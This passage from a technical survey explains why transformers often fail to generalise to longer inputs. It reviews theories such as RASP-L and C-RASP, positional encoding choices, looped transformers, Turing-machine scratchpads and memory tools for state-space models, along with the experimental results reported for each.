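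The number of clocks matters too. He and Wu's method for sorting five kinds of symbol needs four counts, each with its own clock. None of their nine runs with one, two or three clocks fitted the training lengths. With four clocks, one run in three fitted them, and it sorted correctly at every length they tested.

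## Transformers that answer without intermediate steps

The plain recurrent network of Delétang and colleagues scored 100% on all four regular tasks, but their transformer passed 90% on only two of the 15 tasks. It had to work out all the symbols of its answer in a single pass through its layers. Its best run for each task averaged these percentages of correct symbols on strings of 41 to 500 symbols:

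| Task | Transformer | Guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Even pairs | 96.4 | 50 |
| Bucket sort | 91.9 | 20 |
| Reversal | 62.3 | 50 |
| Cycle navigation | 61.9 | 20 |
| Binary addition | 54.3 | 50 |
| Duplication | 52.8 | 50 |
| Parity | 52.0 | 50 |
| Modular arithmetic without brackets | 24.2 | 20 |

The transformer did best on tasks where order hardly matters. Bucket sort only requires a count of each kind of symbol, the moves in cycle navigation lead to the same place in any order, and even pairs depends only on the first and last symbols. Parity is an exception, since the transformer did worse on it even though the order of the bits doesn't affect the answer.

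### Positions that training never reached

Delétang and colleagues suspect that their transformers failed because longer strings produce position signals absent from training. They tried five options: no positional encoding, the sine and cosine encoding of Vaswani and colleagues, and three schemes based on the distance between symbols. The distance-based schemes have the same problem because a 150-symbol string contains distances that no 40-symbol string has.

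The evidence comes from transformers trained to reverse strings. The researchers reduced the first layer's activations, the numbers it computes for each symbol, to two dimensions and plotted them. The activations for strings of 50 symbols looked much like those for 40, the longest training length, but those for 150 symbols were completely different. The plot shows that long strings produce activations unlike those from training, but not that this difference causes the errors. It also leaves parity unexplained, since the answer to that task does not depend on the symbols' positions.

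In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) filled the context window, the longest sequence the model can take in, with several short examples in a row and shifted them at random, so that every position signal was trained. Models that counted from one number to another could handle sequences twice as long as those in training, but models that added numbers did no better than chance on inputs five symbols longer. Untrained position signals cannot explain this difference, although the longer examples still contained new distances between related symbols.

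### Short programs in a transformer-like language

Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference to how easily a transformer can represent each task. They use RASP-L, a restricted version of RASP, which is a programming language whose operations mirror a transformer's. A RASP-L program turns one sequence into another of the same length. Each basic line either applies one operation to every position separately or acts like an attention layer, in which each position selects earlier positions and combines their values. The language has no loops or branches, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers and each line uses at most one.

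RASP-L also restricts what a program can do with positions. A program can check which of two positions comes first and find the next or previous one, but it cannot add position numbers or halve them. Zhou and colleagues exclude such arithmetic because position signals that support it on strings of 20 symbols may fail to do so on strings of 50.

Their conjecture is that a transformer is likely to generalise in length, once it fits its training examples, if three conditions hold:

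- A single transformer can do the task at every length.
- A simple RASP-L program does the task.
- The training examples are varied enough that no shorter RASP-L program fits them and then fails on longer inputs.

The last condition excludes shortcuts like the six-cell increment rule. In effect, the conjecture treats training as a search for the shortest program that fits the examples, with length measured in operations that suit a transformer. Zhou and colleagues claim only that the existence of such a program is a good predictor of success, not that the trained weights contain it.

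Zhou and colleagues' transformers write the answer one symbol at a time and can read what they have already written, so the answer records their progress. To count from 2 to 5, a model only has to find the two endpoints, read the last number it wrote, and either add one or stop. The researchers scored all answers by exact match.

| Task | Example | Simple program | Result on longer inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
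| Count | 2, 5 → 2 3 4 5 | yes | trained to length 50, nearly perfect at 100 |
| Mode (most frequent symbol) | abbcb → b | yes | trained to length 10, median of 50% at 60 |
| Sort | 4 12 3 7 → 3 4 7 12 | yes | trained to length 35, strong at 50 |
| Copy without repeats | acdb → acdb | yes | trained to length 40, perfect at 50 |
| Copy with two symbols | abaab → abaab | none found | failed |
| Addition | 54 + 37 → 91 | none found | chance at 5 symbols beyond training |
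| Parity | 1011 → odd | none found | chance at 5 symbols beyond training |

The successes cover a shorter range than Delétang and colleagues' tests, which went from 40 symbols to 500, whereas copying extended only from length 40 to length 50. Variety in the training lengths also mattered. When all the training sequences for counting had the same length, the model did not generalise at all.

### Looking up the previous occurrence

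Suppose a model has to copy acdb and has written ac so far. It can find the c in the input and write the symbol after it, d. Researchers call a group of attention heads that does this an induction head. The rule doesn't use position numbers, and it works at any length if no symbol repeats.

The rule is ambiguous for abaab. After writing an a, the model finds three a's in the input, followed by b, a and b respectively. To choose between them, it has to track its position in the output and find the matching position in the input, which requires the position arithmetic that RASP-L excludes.

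A model could match the last ten symbols instead of one, but this method would still fail on long strings. A random 40-digit binary string contains, on average, about 0.5 pairs of identical ten-digit stretches, so the method would be right most of the time on training strings up to that length. A random 500-digit string contains about 117 such pairs. Training on short strings therefore does little to correct this method.

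### Programs that count

RASP-L has no complete formal definition, so it is hard to prove that no RASP-L program solves a given task. In *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024) instead used C-RASP, a language whose limits they could prove. At each position, a C-RASP program computes truth values and whole numbers. It can combine truth values, add, subtract and compare numbers, and count the positions so far at which some condition holds. Only counting moves information between positions. An attention head can do the same job by weighting every earlier position equally, which yields the fraction that meet the condition.

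Huang and colleagues also let a program restrict a count to nearby positions and check for repeating patterns of positions, such as every second one. Their example detects whether a string contains one symbol immediately followed by another. For 0 followed by 1, it has five lines:

1. Count the 0s in the position just before this one.
2. Check whether that count is at least 1.
3. Check whether the current symbol is 1 and line 2 is true, so that 01 ends here.
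4. Count the positions so far at which 01 ends.
5. Check whether that count is at least 1.

The answer is the value of line 5 at the last position. On 10010, the program computes:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Line 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Line 3 | no | no | no | yes | no |
| Line 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Line 5 | no | no | no | yes | yes |

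Majority is even simpler, because the program counts the 1s and the 0s and compares the totals. No C-RASP program computes parity. C-RASP can count the 1s, but it has no operation for testing whether a total is even, and comparing the total with a fixed list of numbers fails once strings are long enough for the total to exceed every number on the list. Huang and colleagues also prove that C-RASP cannot determine, for strings of a's, b's and e's, whether the last symbol other than e is a b. A machine that remembers one symbol can do this easily, but a count does not record which symbol came last.

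Their proof for copying and addition uses two imaginary people: Alice, who sees the first half of the input, and Bob, who sees the second. For any task the theory covers, Alice can tell Bob all he needs in a number of bits proportional to log N, where N is the length of her half, because she only has to send summaries such as counts. A count of up to 1,000, for example, fits into 10 bits. But for Bob to write out or check a copy of 1,000 arbitrary binary digits, Alice would have to send all 1,000 bits.

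Theorists have proved that, under standard limits on numerical precision, everything a transformer can compute in one pass is in TC0, the class of problems solvable by constant-depth, polynomial-size circuits with majority gates. This older result cannot explain these failures, because TC0 also contains parity, copying and addition. Huang and colleagues prove that their version of C-RASP covers only part of TC0.

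### The guarantee and its ideal learner

Huang and colleagues prove that a particular learner generalises to longer inputs on every task that has a C-RASP program. For each window size n, the learner considers all transformers that give the correct output on every input of up to n/2 symbols, and chooses one whose complexity score is within 1/n of the lowest possible. The score adds up the number of layers and attention heads, the numerical precision, the size of the weights, and a penalty for attention between distant positions when that attention depends only on position. Once n is large enough, the chosen transformer is correct on all inputs of up to n symbols, twice the training length.

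The proof resembles He and Wu's argument for N_teach. A C-RASP program keeps the complexity score below a fixed limit, so the learner can choose from only finitely many procedures. Long enough inputs rule out all the wrong ones.

Unlike this learner, ordinary training uses a sample of the strings, adjusts the weights step by step, and does not search for the lowest score. Huang and colleagues argue that the usual random starting weights keep the position penalty low, which would give ordinary training a similar preference. The theorem assumes that positions affect the computation only through the distances between them, and it does not establish how large n must be. For tasks without a program, such as copying arbitrary strings, it implies that the learner's transformers must either become ever more complex or make errors.

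The theory predicted the results of ordinary training well. Huang and colleagues trained transformers on eight algorithmic tasks and 17 regular languages, using inputs of up to 50 symbols. They chose the training settings by performance on lengths up to 100, so only their results for lengths 101 to 150 measure unaided generalisation. The transformers generalised on the 13 languages for which the researchers had found C-RASP programs and failed on the four for which they had proved that none exist. Copying was again easy without repeated symbols and hard with them. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) applies C-RASP and an extension of it to transformers with scratchpads.

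### How long the training strings must be

*Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* proves that no algorithm can calculate a sufficient training length from the size of a C-RASP program, even when the program's counts are nested only two deep. The proof uses the fact that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers. For every such equation, one can write a C-RASP program that accepts at least one string exactly when a solution exists. For x · y = z, the program could accept a suitably arranged string with three x's, four y's and twelve z's. If a sufficient training length were computable, one could decide whether the equation has a solution by checking whether this program ever differs from one that rejects everything, on strings up to that length.

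The same work gives a computable limit for a restricted form of C-RASP, in which a program can add counts and compare the result with a fixed number but cannot subtract one count from another. Such a program can check whether a string has at least five 1s, but not whether it has more 1s than 0s. These programs have the same power as transformers that store every number at a fixed precision. In the worst case, the training length they need grows exponentially with the size of the program.

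C-RASP can express parity if the number of 1s has a limit, because the program can list every even total up to that limit. But transformers fail at this limited parity even when the limit is about 50. Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trace this failure to program size in *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression*. A program that checks whether the number of 1s is even and at most 2k needs a list of k + 1 totals, while one that checks whether there are more than k 1s only has to contain the number k, which takes about log k binary digits.

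A proof shows that the number of training strings sufficient for such tasks grows exponentially with program size, whereas the earlier estimate was doubly exponential. It also shows that for any two programs, some string that separates them has a short description, even if the string itself is very long. For example, "0 repeated a million times, then 1" describes a million and one symbols. The resulting upper bound is exponential in k for limited parity but only polynomial in k for the threshold task. In the accompanying experiments, transformers generalised almost perfectly on the threshold task and failed on limited parity at moderate values of k. The upper bound makes this failure understandable but does not prove that training needs that many strings.

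Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026), in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, calculate how the length of the training strings trades off against their number. They consider fixed-precision transformers without positional encodings and a learner that draws random weights until the network fits every training example. As such a transformer reads a string, it moves through a series of internal situations and can never return to one it has left. Henry and colleagues use this to find a length C that depends on the sizes of the trained network and of a network that does the task correctly. If the two networks agree on every string of up to C symbols, they agree on all strings.

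For N random training strings of up to K symbols from an alphabet of s symbols, the learner's error on longer strings is, with high probability, at most

B / (N × a(K)).

B depends on the sizes of the two networks and on how certain the result has to be. The function a(K) is the probability of at least C successes in K independent attempts that each succeed with probability 1/s. It is a lower estimate of the chance that a string is long enough to bring both networks to their final situation. If K is below C, a(K) is zero and the formula gives no guarantee.

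With two symbols and C = 10, a(10) is 1/1,024 and a(20) is 0.59. Doubling the training length from 10 to 20 therefore reduces the number of strings needed for the same guarantee by a factor of about 600. Increasing the length beyond 20 helps little, because a(K) cannot exceed 1.

An experiment by Henry and colleagues, in which a network must decide whether all 15 letters of an alphabet have appeared, shows why very short strings can be uninformative. Only about three in a million random 15-letter strings contain every letter, so a network trained on such strings would get almost no positive examples. Across three families of tasks, training on longer strings could greatly reduce the number of strings needed for good results at five times the training length. More complex tasks required longer strings and more of them, while network size had relatively little effect. The constants in the formula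 are too large to give realistic numbers for a particular model.

### Seven theories on the same tasks

Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, compared seven theories on 19 tasks, including parity, majority, binary addition, bracket matching and graph searches. They classified each task as easy or hard under each theory, and proved new results where existing results did not settle the classification.

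The first experiment tested whether a transformer with four layers could learn a task at a given input size, from 8 to 256, using up to 65,536 training examples and five random seeds. The second trained transformers on sizes 8 to 32 and tested them up to 256. It used three model sizes, nine positional encodings and five seeds, which makes 135 runs per task. A task counted as easy for longer inputs if a single run stayed above 90% at every size, after an adjustment for guessing. The table gives the number of correct predictions:

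| Theory | What limits a transformer in this theory | Fixed size (of 19) | Longer inputs (of 16) |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-RASP | only counts pass between positions | 16 | 13 |
| Star-free | each head attends to one earlier position | 15 | 10 |
| AC0 | constant-depth circuits without majority gates | 12 | 8 |
| BAPO | little information passes from earlier to later symbols | 12 | 8 |
| TC0 | constant-depth circuits with majority gates | 10 | 8 |
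| MPC | parallel machines exchange limited messages in a few rounds | 10 | 8 |
| Sensitivity | small input changes often change the answer | 6 of 9 | 5 of 6 |

Most of the tasks turned out to be hard, so these scores should be compared with a baseline that predicts every task is hard. That baseline would have been right on 11 of 19 tasks in the first experiment and 10 of 16 in the second. C-RASP clearly beats this baseline, but on longer inputs the star-free theory only equals it, and AC0, TC0, MPC and BAPO do worse. In a third experiment, pretrained language models had to answer without reasoning first. The baseline would have been right on 15 of those 17 tasks, and C-RASP on 12.

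Predictions based on C-RASP were wrong for longer inputs on three tasks: one induction task and two bracket-matching tasks with a depth limit. In the induction task, the model has to find an earlier occurrence of a symbol and report what followed it. This task is predicted to be hard because C-RASP's counts cannot select positions by content. Huang and colleagues' version can also refer to neighbouring positions and can express some forms of the task, so this error may depend on the version and the exact task. C-RASP programs exist for the bracket tasks, and the transformers learned these tasks at the training sizes, but their solutions did not work on longer strings.

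Several theories predicted that transformers would fail at parity, but possibly for the wrong reason. Transformers trained on 65,536 examples of eight-bit strings got only 50% to 59% of those examples right. There are just 256 such strings, so the difficulty begins before length matters. According to the sensitivity theory, changing any one of a string's n bits changes its parity, so the weights that compute it must be very precise. Small errors in these weights ruin the result, which makes it hard for training to find them. In majority, changing one bit usually doesn't change the answer.

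However, the sensitivity theory covers only some of the tasks, and it wrongly predicts that addition is easy. The difficulty with addition may also come partly from training. At larger sizes, Altabaa and colleagues found that accuracy varied widely between seeds and was still rising as they added data.

### Choosing or redesigning the positions

No positional encoding worked best for every task in Altabaa and colleagues' experiments. Encodings built from sines and cosines worked for retrieving an item by its number from a limited range, and encodings based on distance worked for the induction task. Bracket matching without a depth limit worked only with no encoding, and only one of the 135 runs succeeded. Left-to-right transformers can work without an encoding because each position receives input only from earlier ones, which provides some information about order.

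A designer who chooses an encoding because it suits the task supplies knowledge about the task. The random shifts in Zhou and colleagues' training supply much less of this knowledge. The designer must provide enough position signals for the longest test input, but does not need to know which symbols belong together.

Other designers build the structure of arithmetic into the encoding, for example by giving all digits with the same place value the same position signal. The model then doesn't have to learn which digits correspond. Fan, Du and colleagues (2024) point out in *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* that such encodings may not be useful for other tasks.

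### Index hints

Index hints supply similar information in the input. Zhou and colleagues put a marker before every digit, so that 54 + 37 = 91 becomes a5b4 + a3b7 = a9b1, where a marks the tens and b marks the units. To calculate a digit of the sum, the model can look up the matching marker in each number instead of searching by position. The same kind of lookup works for copying unique symbols. Each place needs its own marker, and the designer has to know which digits belong together.

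With these hints, models generalised on random sums whether they wrote the highest or the lowest digit first. Zhou and colleagues then tested sums with the longest possible carry, such as 381 + 619 = 1000. Models that wrote the lowest digit first mostly reached perfect scores on 50-digit sums after training on somewhat more than 40 digits. Models that wrote the highest digit first did not generalise at all, because they have to work out the whole carry before writing anything. A model that starts with the lowest digit can work out the current carry from the digit it has just written and the two digits above it in the column.

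Changing the training data also let models generalise when they wrote the highest digit first, which is the harder order. Zhou and colleagues chose the length of the carry at random and then drew numbers that produce it, rather than drawing the numbers independently. This method also requires the designer to know that long carries are the difficult cases.

### Repeating a block of layers

Fan and colleagues remove the fixed limit on depth with a looped transformer, which passes the sequence through the same block of layers repeatedly, so extra depth needs no more weights. The model adds the original input again before each repetition and uses no positional encoding.

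This design suits tasks that a RASP-L program can do if it runs inside a loop. Fan and colleagues give such programs for copying, parity and binary addition. Their copying program moves the sequence one place to the right in each round, and their parity program also combines the moved bits with a running answer. Addition repeats two operations: add each pair of digits without carrying, and move the carries to the next place. For 011 + 001, which is three plus one, the rounds go like this:

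| Round | Sum without carries | Carries after moving |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 011 | 001 |
| 1 | 010 | 010 |
| 2 | 000 | 100 |
| 3 | 100 | 000 |

The two starting entries are the numbers themselves, and the answer is 100, which is four in binary. Fan and colleagues' program uses n + 1 rounds for two n-digit numbers.

Training provides only inputs and final answers, but the designer sets how many times the block runs for each input. The model must solve a ten-bit parity problem in ten rounds and an eleven-bit problem in eleven, and the easiest way to do both is to process one bit per round. At test time, the model either receives the correct number of rounds or uses the number that gives the most confident answer. Fan and colleagues report that this method generalises to longer inputs better than the standard transformers they tested.

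Success is unreliable, however. Kuo, Chayti and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping*, trained looped transformers on binary sums of fewer than 20 digits and tested them on 20 to 60. All runs learned the short sums, but some stayed accurate far beyond the training range while others failed soon after leaving it. When the number of rounds equalled the number of digits, average accuracy on long sums had a standard deviation of 12.2 percentage points between runs. For an ordinary transformer with 60 layers, the standard deviation was 0.5 points, because all of its runs failed similarly.

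Kuo and colleagues suspect that the strict link between length and number of rounds is part of the problem. They loosened it by adding a random number between −5 and 5 to the number of rounds during training. This made the runs more alike, improved typical accuracy, and made the answer less sensitive to exactly when the model stopped. A range of −10 to 10 also reduced the variation, but accuracy was lower than with the narrower range.

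Kuo and colleagues also trained the model to choose its own number of rounds. A small added component assigns a probability to each possible stopping point. One point is sampled during training, and the component learns to favour points where the error is low. Of the schedules compared, this one had the highest accuracy and the least variation between runs on addition, on matching one kind of bracket, and on listing the distinct symbols in a string. On copying, it did not have both advantages. They warn that a model can learn to stop consistently and still repeat a computation that fails on long inputs.

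With learned stopping, the designer doesn't need a formula for the number of rounds but must still set a maximum, which was 30 at test time. The main accuracy figures use a more generous standard, counting an answer as correct if it is right after any number of rounds up to two more than the input length. A user without the answer key could not tell which round that was. Random sums are also a mild test of a loop, because only about 1.2% of random 60-digit binary sums contain a carry that passes through ten or more further columns. A model could therefore score well on them without being able to carry across a whole number.

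## Transformers that write out the machine's steps

A looped transformer keeps its intermediate results inside the network as lists of numbers, while a transformer with a scratchpad writes them out as symbols, which it can read back before it writes the next step. Nye and colleagues' scratchpads recorded the carries in a sum. Writing out a Turing machine's whole tape after every step is more general, because it works for any task a Turing machine can do.

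### Copying the tape with one change

A Turing machine changes at most one symbol per step, so each line of the scratchpad is a copy of the previous line with a small change. A letter can mark the head's position, with a for a 0 under the head and b for a 1. The increment of 1011 then takes four lines:

| Line | Tape | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101b | none yet |
| 2 | 10b0 | last digit becomes 0, head moves left |
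| 3 | 1a00 | next digit becomes 0, head moves left |
| 4 | 1100 | the 0 becomes 1, machine halts |

The machine has only one working state, so the scratchpad doesn't need a symbol for it. To write a symbol on a new line, the model needs the symbol in the same place on the previous line and the one to its right:

- If the old symbol is b, write 0. If it is a, write 1.
- If the symbol to its right is b, the head is about to arrive, so write the letter for the old symbol.
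- Otherwise, copy the old symbol.

These rules are the same at every length, and a carry can travel any distance because the model moves it one cell at a time. But to copy from the previous line, the model has to find the right place in it, which is further back when the string is longer. Transformers often fail at this when symbols repeat. The scratchpad is also long, taking about 10,000 symbols to increment a 0 followed by 99 ones. A model that gets one symbol in 10,000 wrong would complete only about 37% of such runs without a mistake.

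### Turing Programs

*Universal Length Generalization with Turing Programs* uses the name Turing Programs for scratchpads of this kind. The researchers trained a transformer with 150 million weights on sums of numbers with 2 to 50 decimal digits. For 4324 + 139, it writes:

| Scratchpad | Calculation |
|---|---|
| 4324+139 | none yet |
| 432e+13j(1,3) | 4 + 9 = 13, write 3 and carry 1 |
| 43c+1d(0,63) | 2 + 3 + 1 = 6 |
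| 4d+b(0,463) | 3 + 1 = 4 |
| e+^(0,4463) | 4 + nothing = 4 |
| 4463 | answer |

The letters a to j stand for the digits 0 to 9 in the current column, and the brackets hold the carry and the result so far. Each line handles a whole column, while a machine with one head would have to travel between the two numbers, so this is not a literal machine trace. The layout also makes matching digits much easier, because each line omits the digits already processed, which keeps the next pair at the ends of the two numbers.

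The model uses a positional encoding called Hard-ALiBi, which limits how far some attention heads can reach. In the best version for addition, six of the 16 heads in each layer had limited windows. The first could attend only to the nearest symbol, the second to the nearest two, and so on up to six. The other ten could attend to everything and received no position signal. Together, the two groups can copy text as an induction head does, but they match the last few symbols instead of only one. The short windows stay the same size for every input, so longer sums produce no position signals that the model didn't see in training.

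On sums of two 100-digit numbers, twice as long as any in training, the model got 98% of answers exactly right. It did much better than a model that answered without a scratchpad, although results on longer sums varied considerably between five seeds. Writing out a 100-digit sum takes about 15,000 symbols, but the model needs to take in only the latest 500 because each line depends only on the one before.

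Models trained on multiplication with 50-digit numbers also generalized to 100 digits, with 97.1% accuracy for one-digit multipliers and 96.8% for three-digit ones. Each line of this scratchpad gives the product of one digit and the whole multiplier. There are at most 10,000 such products for three-digit multipliers, and the model must calculate each one without intermediate steps.

### Single steps of random machines

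The same researchers tested whether the method works for arbitrary machines by generating ten at random, each with 5 states, 15 symbols and therefore 75 entries in its rule table. For each training example, they drew a random tape of 2 to 50 symbols, a random state and a random head position, and the model had to write the transition and the next tape. The model was nearly perfect on tapes two to three times as long as those in training.

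But the test covered only one step at a time, and the researchers point out that errors could build up over a full run. Their addition tests used 288 examples per length. If the machine tests used as many, a model with a perfect score could still get 1% of steps wrong, and at that rate only about 5% of 300-step runs would succeed.

Random tapes are also unusually easy to copy. On a random 150-symbol tape with 15 kinds of symbol, the chance that any five-symbol stretch occurs twice is only about 1.4%, so five symbols are usually enough to identify a position on the tape. A binary tape with 70 cells, however, must repeat some six-symbol stretch, because only 64 different ones exist. Running a machine can add to the repetition by filling the tape with identical symbols, as the increment machine does when it turns a long string of 1s into 0s.

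Repeated stretches also limit the accompanying theorem, which concerns RASP programs that do no arithmetic on position numbers. For any chosen n, a program whose length is proportional to n can simulate a Turing machine for a number of steps exponential in n, under two conditions:

- Neither the input nor any later tape contains the same stretch of n symbols twice.
- The head never leaves the cells that held the input.

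The increment machine breaks both conditions on a long string of 1s, because the string repeats itself and the carry ends in the blank cell on the left. The researchers suggest adding random symbols around the input to give the head more room. The theorem shows that suitable programs exist, but not that training finds them. Longer runs may also need a larger n and so a different program.

### Program traces for a pretrained model

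*The Imitation Game* applies a looser version of the idea to Qwen2.5-7B, a pretrained language model with about seven billion weights. For each of 18 tasks, including addition, sorting and string reversal, the researchers wrote a Python program that prints its steps as it runs. The printed traces follow three rules:

- Every step appears in order, with all loops written out.
- Each step is small enough to contain no loop of its own.
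- Each step first repeats the data it needs, so the model can retrieve the data before calculating with it.

To reverse abc, the trace first numbers the characters. It then lists them from last to first, each with the result so far: character 3 is c, giving c; character 2 is b, giving cb; and character 1 is a, giving cba. The numbers let the model find each character by its position instead of by matching the surrounding text.

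For most tasks, training used 100,000 short examples. On addition, where the training numbers had 10 to 30 digits, the model got 92.5% of answers right at 31 to 40 digits and 86.5% at 41 to 50. On the same two ranges, the same base model scored 34.5% and 24.0% with index hints, and 35.5% and 35.0% with reversed digits. The test numbers differed in length and sometimes had a decimal point, which makes digits harder to match in the two older formats.

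To find out which rules matter, the researchers removed them one at a time. The table gives the percentage of correct answers in the longest test range for one task of each type:

| Type of algorithm | Base model | All three rules | Larger steps | Not all steps in order | Data not repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation (follows a procedure directly) | 38.6 | 90.0 | 73.6 | 75.4 | 88.0 |
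| Iteration (repeats an update) | 17.0 | 84.4 | 61.2 | 54.0 | 67.6 |
| Recursion (a procedure calls itself) | 3.0 | 87.0 | 32.0 | 30.8 | 84.8 |
| Greedy (takes the best next option) | 3.4 | 62.0 | 16.0 | 11.2 | 30.8 |
| Dynamic programming (builds on smaller cases) | 13.0 | 71.8 | 61.0 | 74.2 | 74.8 |

The researchers conclude that removing any of the rules causes a sharp drop in performance, but this is not true of every task. Repeating the data made little difference for recursion, and on the dynamic programming task the model did slightly better without either of the last two rules. Removing the conversational wording from the traces had little effect.

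Training on some tasks did not significantly help with others that use the same type of algorithm, so the model seems to have learned separate procedures rather than a general ability to run programs. Adding a few longer examples to the training data quickly raised most of the weaker scores, but the new scores do not measure generalisation to unseen lengths. Pretraining also makes the evidence harder to interpret, because numbers such as 89 had already appeared in the model's pretraining data before it had to use them as labels in a long string.

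### What a scratchpad cannot add

Theorists have proved that a transformer with a long enough scratchpad can simulate any Turing machine. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* shows that transformers lose much of this power if they must also be guaranteed to generalise to longer inputs. It proves that if a C-RASP program chooses each scratchpad symbol from a fixed alphabet, any yes-or-no problem the program solves is in TC0, however long the scratchpad is.

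The proof adapts Huang and colleagues' argument about Alice and Bob. Alice now has the whole input and Bob writes the scratchpad, but he still needs only a short list of counts from her. However much Bob writes, he learns nothing more about the input, so his answer depends only on her message. A circuit can therefore calculate the counts and look up the answer in a table. The table has one entry per possible message, or about a million entries for three counts and an input of 100 symbols. For a given program, its size grows only polynomially with the input length, and TC0 circuits can do both the counting and the lookup.

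Copying, reversing, inverting and incrementing strings are all in TC0, so the theorem does not rule them out. But the argument behind the theorem does rule them out, at least for arbitrary strings, because Alice can send far fewer distinct messages than there are strings to output.

Jiang, Hahn and colleagues (2025), in *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete*, had already proved that C-RASP scratchpads cannot recognise palindromes. They also found that such scratchpads can do everything a Turing machine can when the input is a single symbol repeated. A count then holds all the information in the input, and the scratchpad can use it to decide, for example, whether the length is prime. The scratchpads can also match a Turing machine on other inputs if the model receives suitable extra signals about the relative positions of symbols.

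### Cell labels and logged changes

*Barriers to Universal Reasoning* traces the difficulty of simulating a Turing machine to two operations. One is copying, which requires the model to find the right cell among many that look alike. The other is finding a cell's latest value when the scratchpad records several, which is hard because counting the values does not show which came last.

The remedy for the first problem is to give every cell its own label. The input 1011 becomes 1 c1 0 c2 1 c3 1 c4, and the scratchpad refers to cells by label instead of copying the tape. For the second problem, the scratchpad records each change as a pair of old and new values. Adapted to the increment machine, whose head starts on the last digit, the log is:

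| Step | State | Cell | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | carry | c4 | 1 → 0 |
| 2 | carry | c3 | 1 → 0 |
| 3 | carry | c2 | 0 → 1 |

The model then lists the cells in order with their current values, which gives 1100.

The model can now find a cell's current value by counting. For each symbol, it starts with 1 if the cell originally held that symbol and 0 otherwise, adds the number of times the cell changed to that symbol, and subtracts the number of times it changed from that symbol. The total is 1 for the current symbol and 0 for every other. Suppose a cell starts as 1 and then changes 1 → 0, 0 → 1 and 1 → 0. The total for 0 is 0 + 2 − 1 = 1, and the total for 1 is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, so the cell now holds 0.

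Each step takes four symbols, counting a separator, whatever the length of the tape. Incrementing a 0 followed by 99 ones takes about 400 symbols for the steps and 200 for the answer, compared with about 10,000 when the model copies the tape at every step.

The alphabet has to grow with the input, because every cell needs a different label. To train labels that short strings would not normally reach, the experimenter starts the numbering at a random point, so a string of 30 symbols might use labels 17 to 46. The model only has to check whether two labels are equal or adjacent, so the labels help in the same way as He and Wu's matches. With such labels, an idealised learner can learn any function that a Turing machine computes and generalise to longer inputs. A real transformer can read only a limited number of symbols, so it needs only a limited number of labels.

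The experiments used transformers with 25 million weights, trained on problems of up to size 30 and tested up to 60:

| Task | Change to the scratchpad | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Parity | writes only when the parity changes | generalised to twice the training length, while the ordinary scratchpad failed |
| Evaluating true-or-false formulas | labels | clear improvement |
| Tracking five objects through swaps | labels | generalised to about 1.7 times the training length |
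| Tracking five objects through swaps | labels and logged changes | further improvement |

In the parity scratchpad, the model alternates "even" and "odd" until it has written one more symbol than there are 1s in the input. For 1101, it writes "even, odd, even, odd". These steps don't follow a machine that reads one bit at a time. The model can produce them by comparing two counts, without finding a particular bit.

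In a version of the swap task with only two kinds of object, labels greatly reduced copying errors. Wrong updates became the main problem at longer lengths, but logging the changes kept them rare. Training was less reliable on the original five-object task. With up to 50 swaps in training, only one run generalised, and the researchers suspect the models needed more training. The main results are also biased somewhat upward because they come from the best three seeds for each format, chosen partly by their accuracy on longer problems. No experiment had a transformer run a complete Turing machine in the proposed format.

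### Why the limit and the successes can both hold

The negative theorem concerns an idealised learner that must generalise to test lengths arbitrarily far beyond its training range. For a task outside TC0, it implies that some choice of test lengths makes this learner fail repeatedly as the training range grows. The theorem is consistent with the success of Turing Programs at 100 digits because it does not predict failure at exactly twice the training length or describe ordinary training on random examples.

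The tests of Turing Programs also left out the hardest inputs. Two random 100-digit decimal numbers have only about a 2% chance of containing the same six-digit stretch twice, so matching the last few symbols is usually enough to find the right place. The theory suggests that accuracy should fall on tapes with long repeated stretches, such as a single 1 among hundreds of 0s. The addition and multiplication tests were unlikely to reveal such a drop because they used random digits.

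The results of *The Imitation Game* are compatible with the limit for similar reasons. Its test inputs are only a few times longer than its training inputs, and some of its traces number the items in the input, which works much like cell labels.

### Recurrent models with a memory tool

Instead of searching through its own scratchpad, a model can use a separate program to find symbols. *To Infinity and Beyond* tests this with state-space models, which, much like recurrent networks, process a sequence step by step with a memory of fixed size. They need less computation than transformers on long inputs, but their fixed memory limits what they can do without outside help. A memory of b bits has 2ᵇ possible settings, and the setting at the end of the input determines the answer. If the model has to copy random strings of b + 10 bits, it can therefore be right on at most one in 1,024. A scratchpad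 doesn't help, because the model has to keep track of what it wrote there using the same memory.

The tool lets the model create pointers into the text, move them one symbol left or right, and read the symbols under them. The model's notes and answers become part of the text that the pointers can reach, but its commands and their results do not. This is enough to simulate a Turing machine, with the text as the tape and the model's notes recording the state. The researchers prove that a simple learner can generalise to arbitrary lengths from traces of such runs. Their learner matches strings against its training data, and it succeeds once the traces cover most of the relevant combinations of state and symbol.

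The models trained on traces of long addition with numbers of at most five digits. The state-space model Mamba and an LSTM then added 1,000-digit numbers perfectly, with every step of the trace correct. Transformers trained on the same traces did not generalise. Without the tool, or with only one use of it, the models generalised little or not at all.

For multiplication, the training numbers had up to ten digits and the multiplier had one or two. The table shows the longest number at which each model scored above 5%, with its accuracy there:

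| Model | One-digit multiplier | Two-digit multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Mamba | 1,000 digits (100%) | 1,000 digits (100%) |
| LSTM | 500 digits (100%) | 100 digits (100%) |
| Pythia (transformer) | 20 digits (79%) | 14 digits (12%) |
| Mistral (transformer with limited attention range) | 13 digits (25%) | 20 digits (33%) |

With a two-digit multiplier, the LSTM's score dropped abruptly, from perfect at 100 digits to no more than 5% at every longer length tested.

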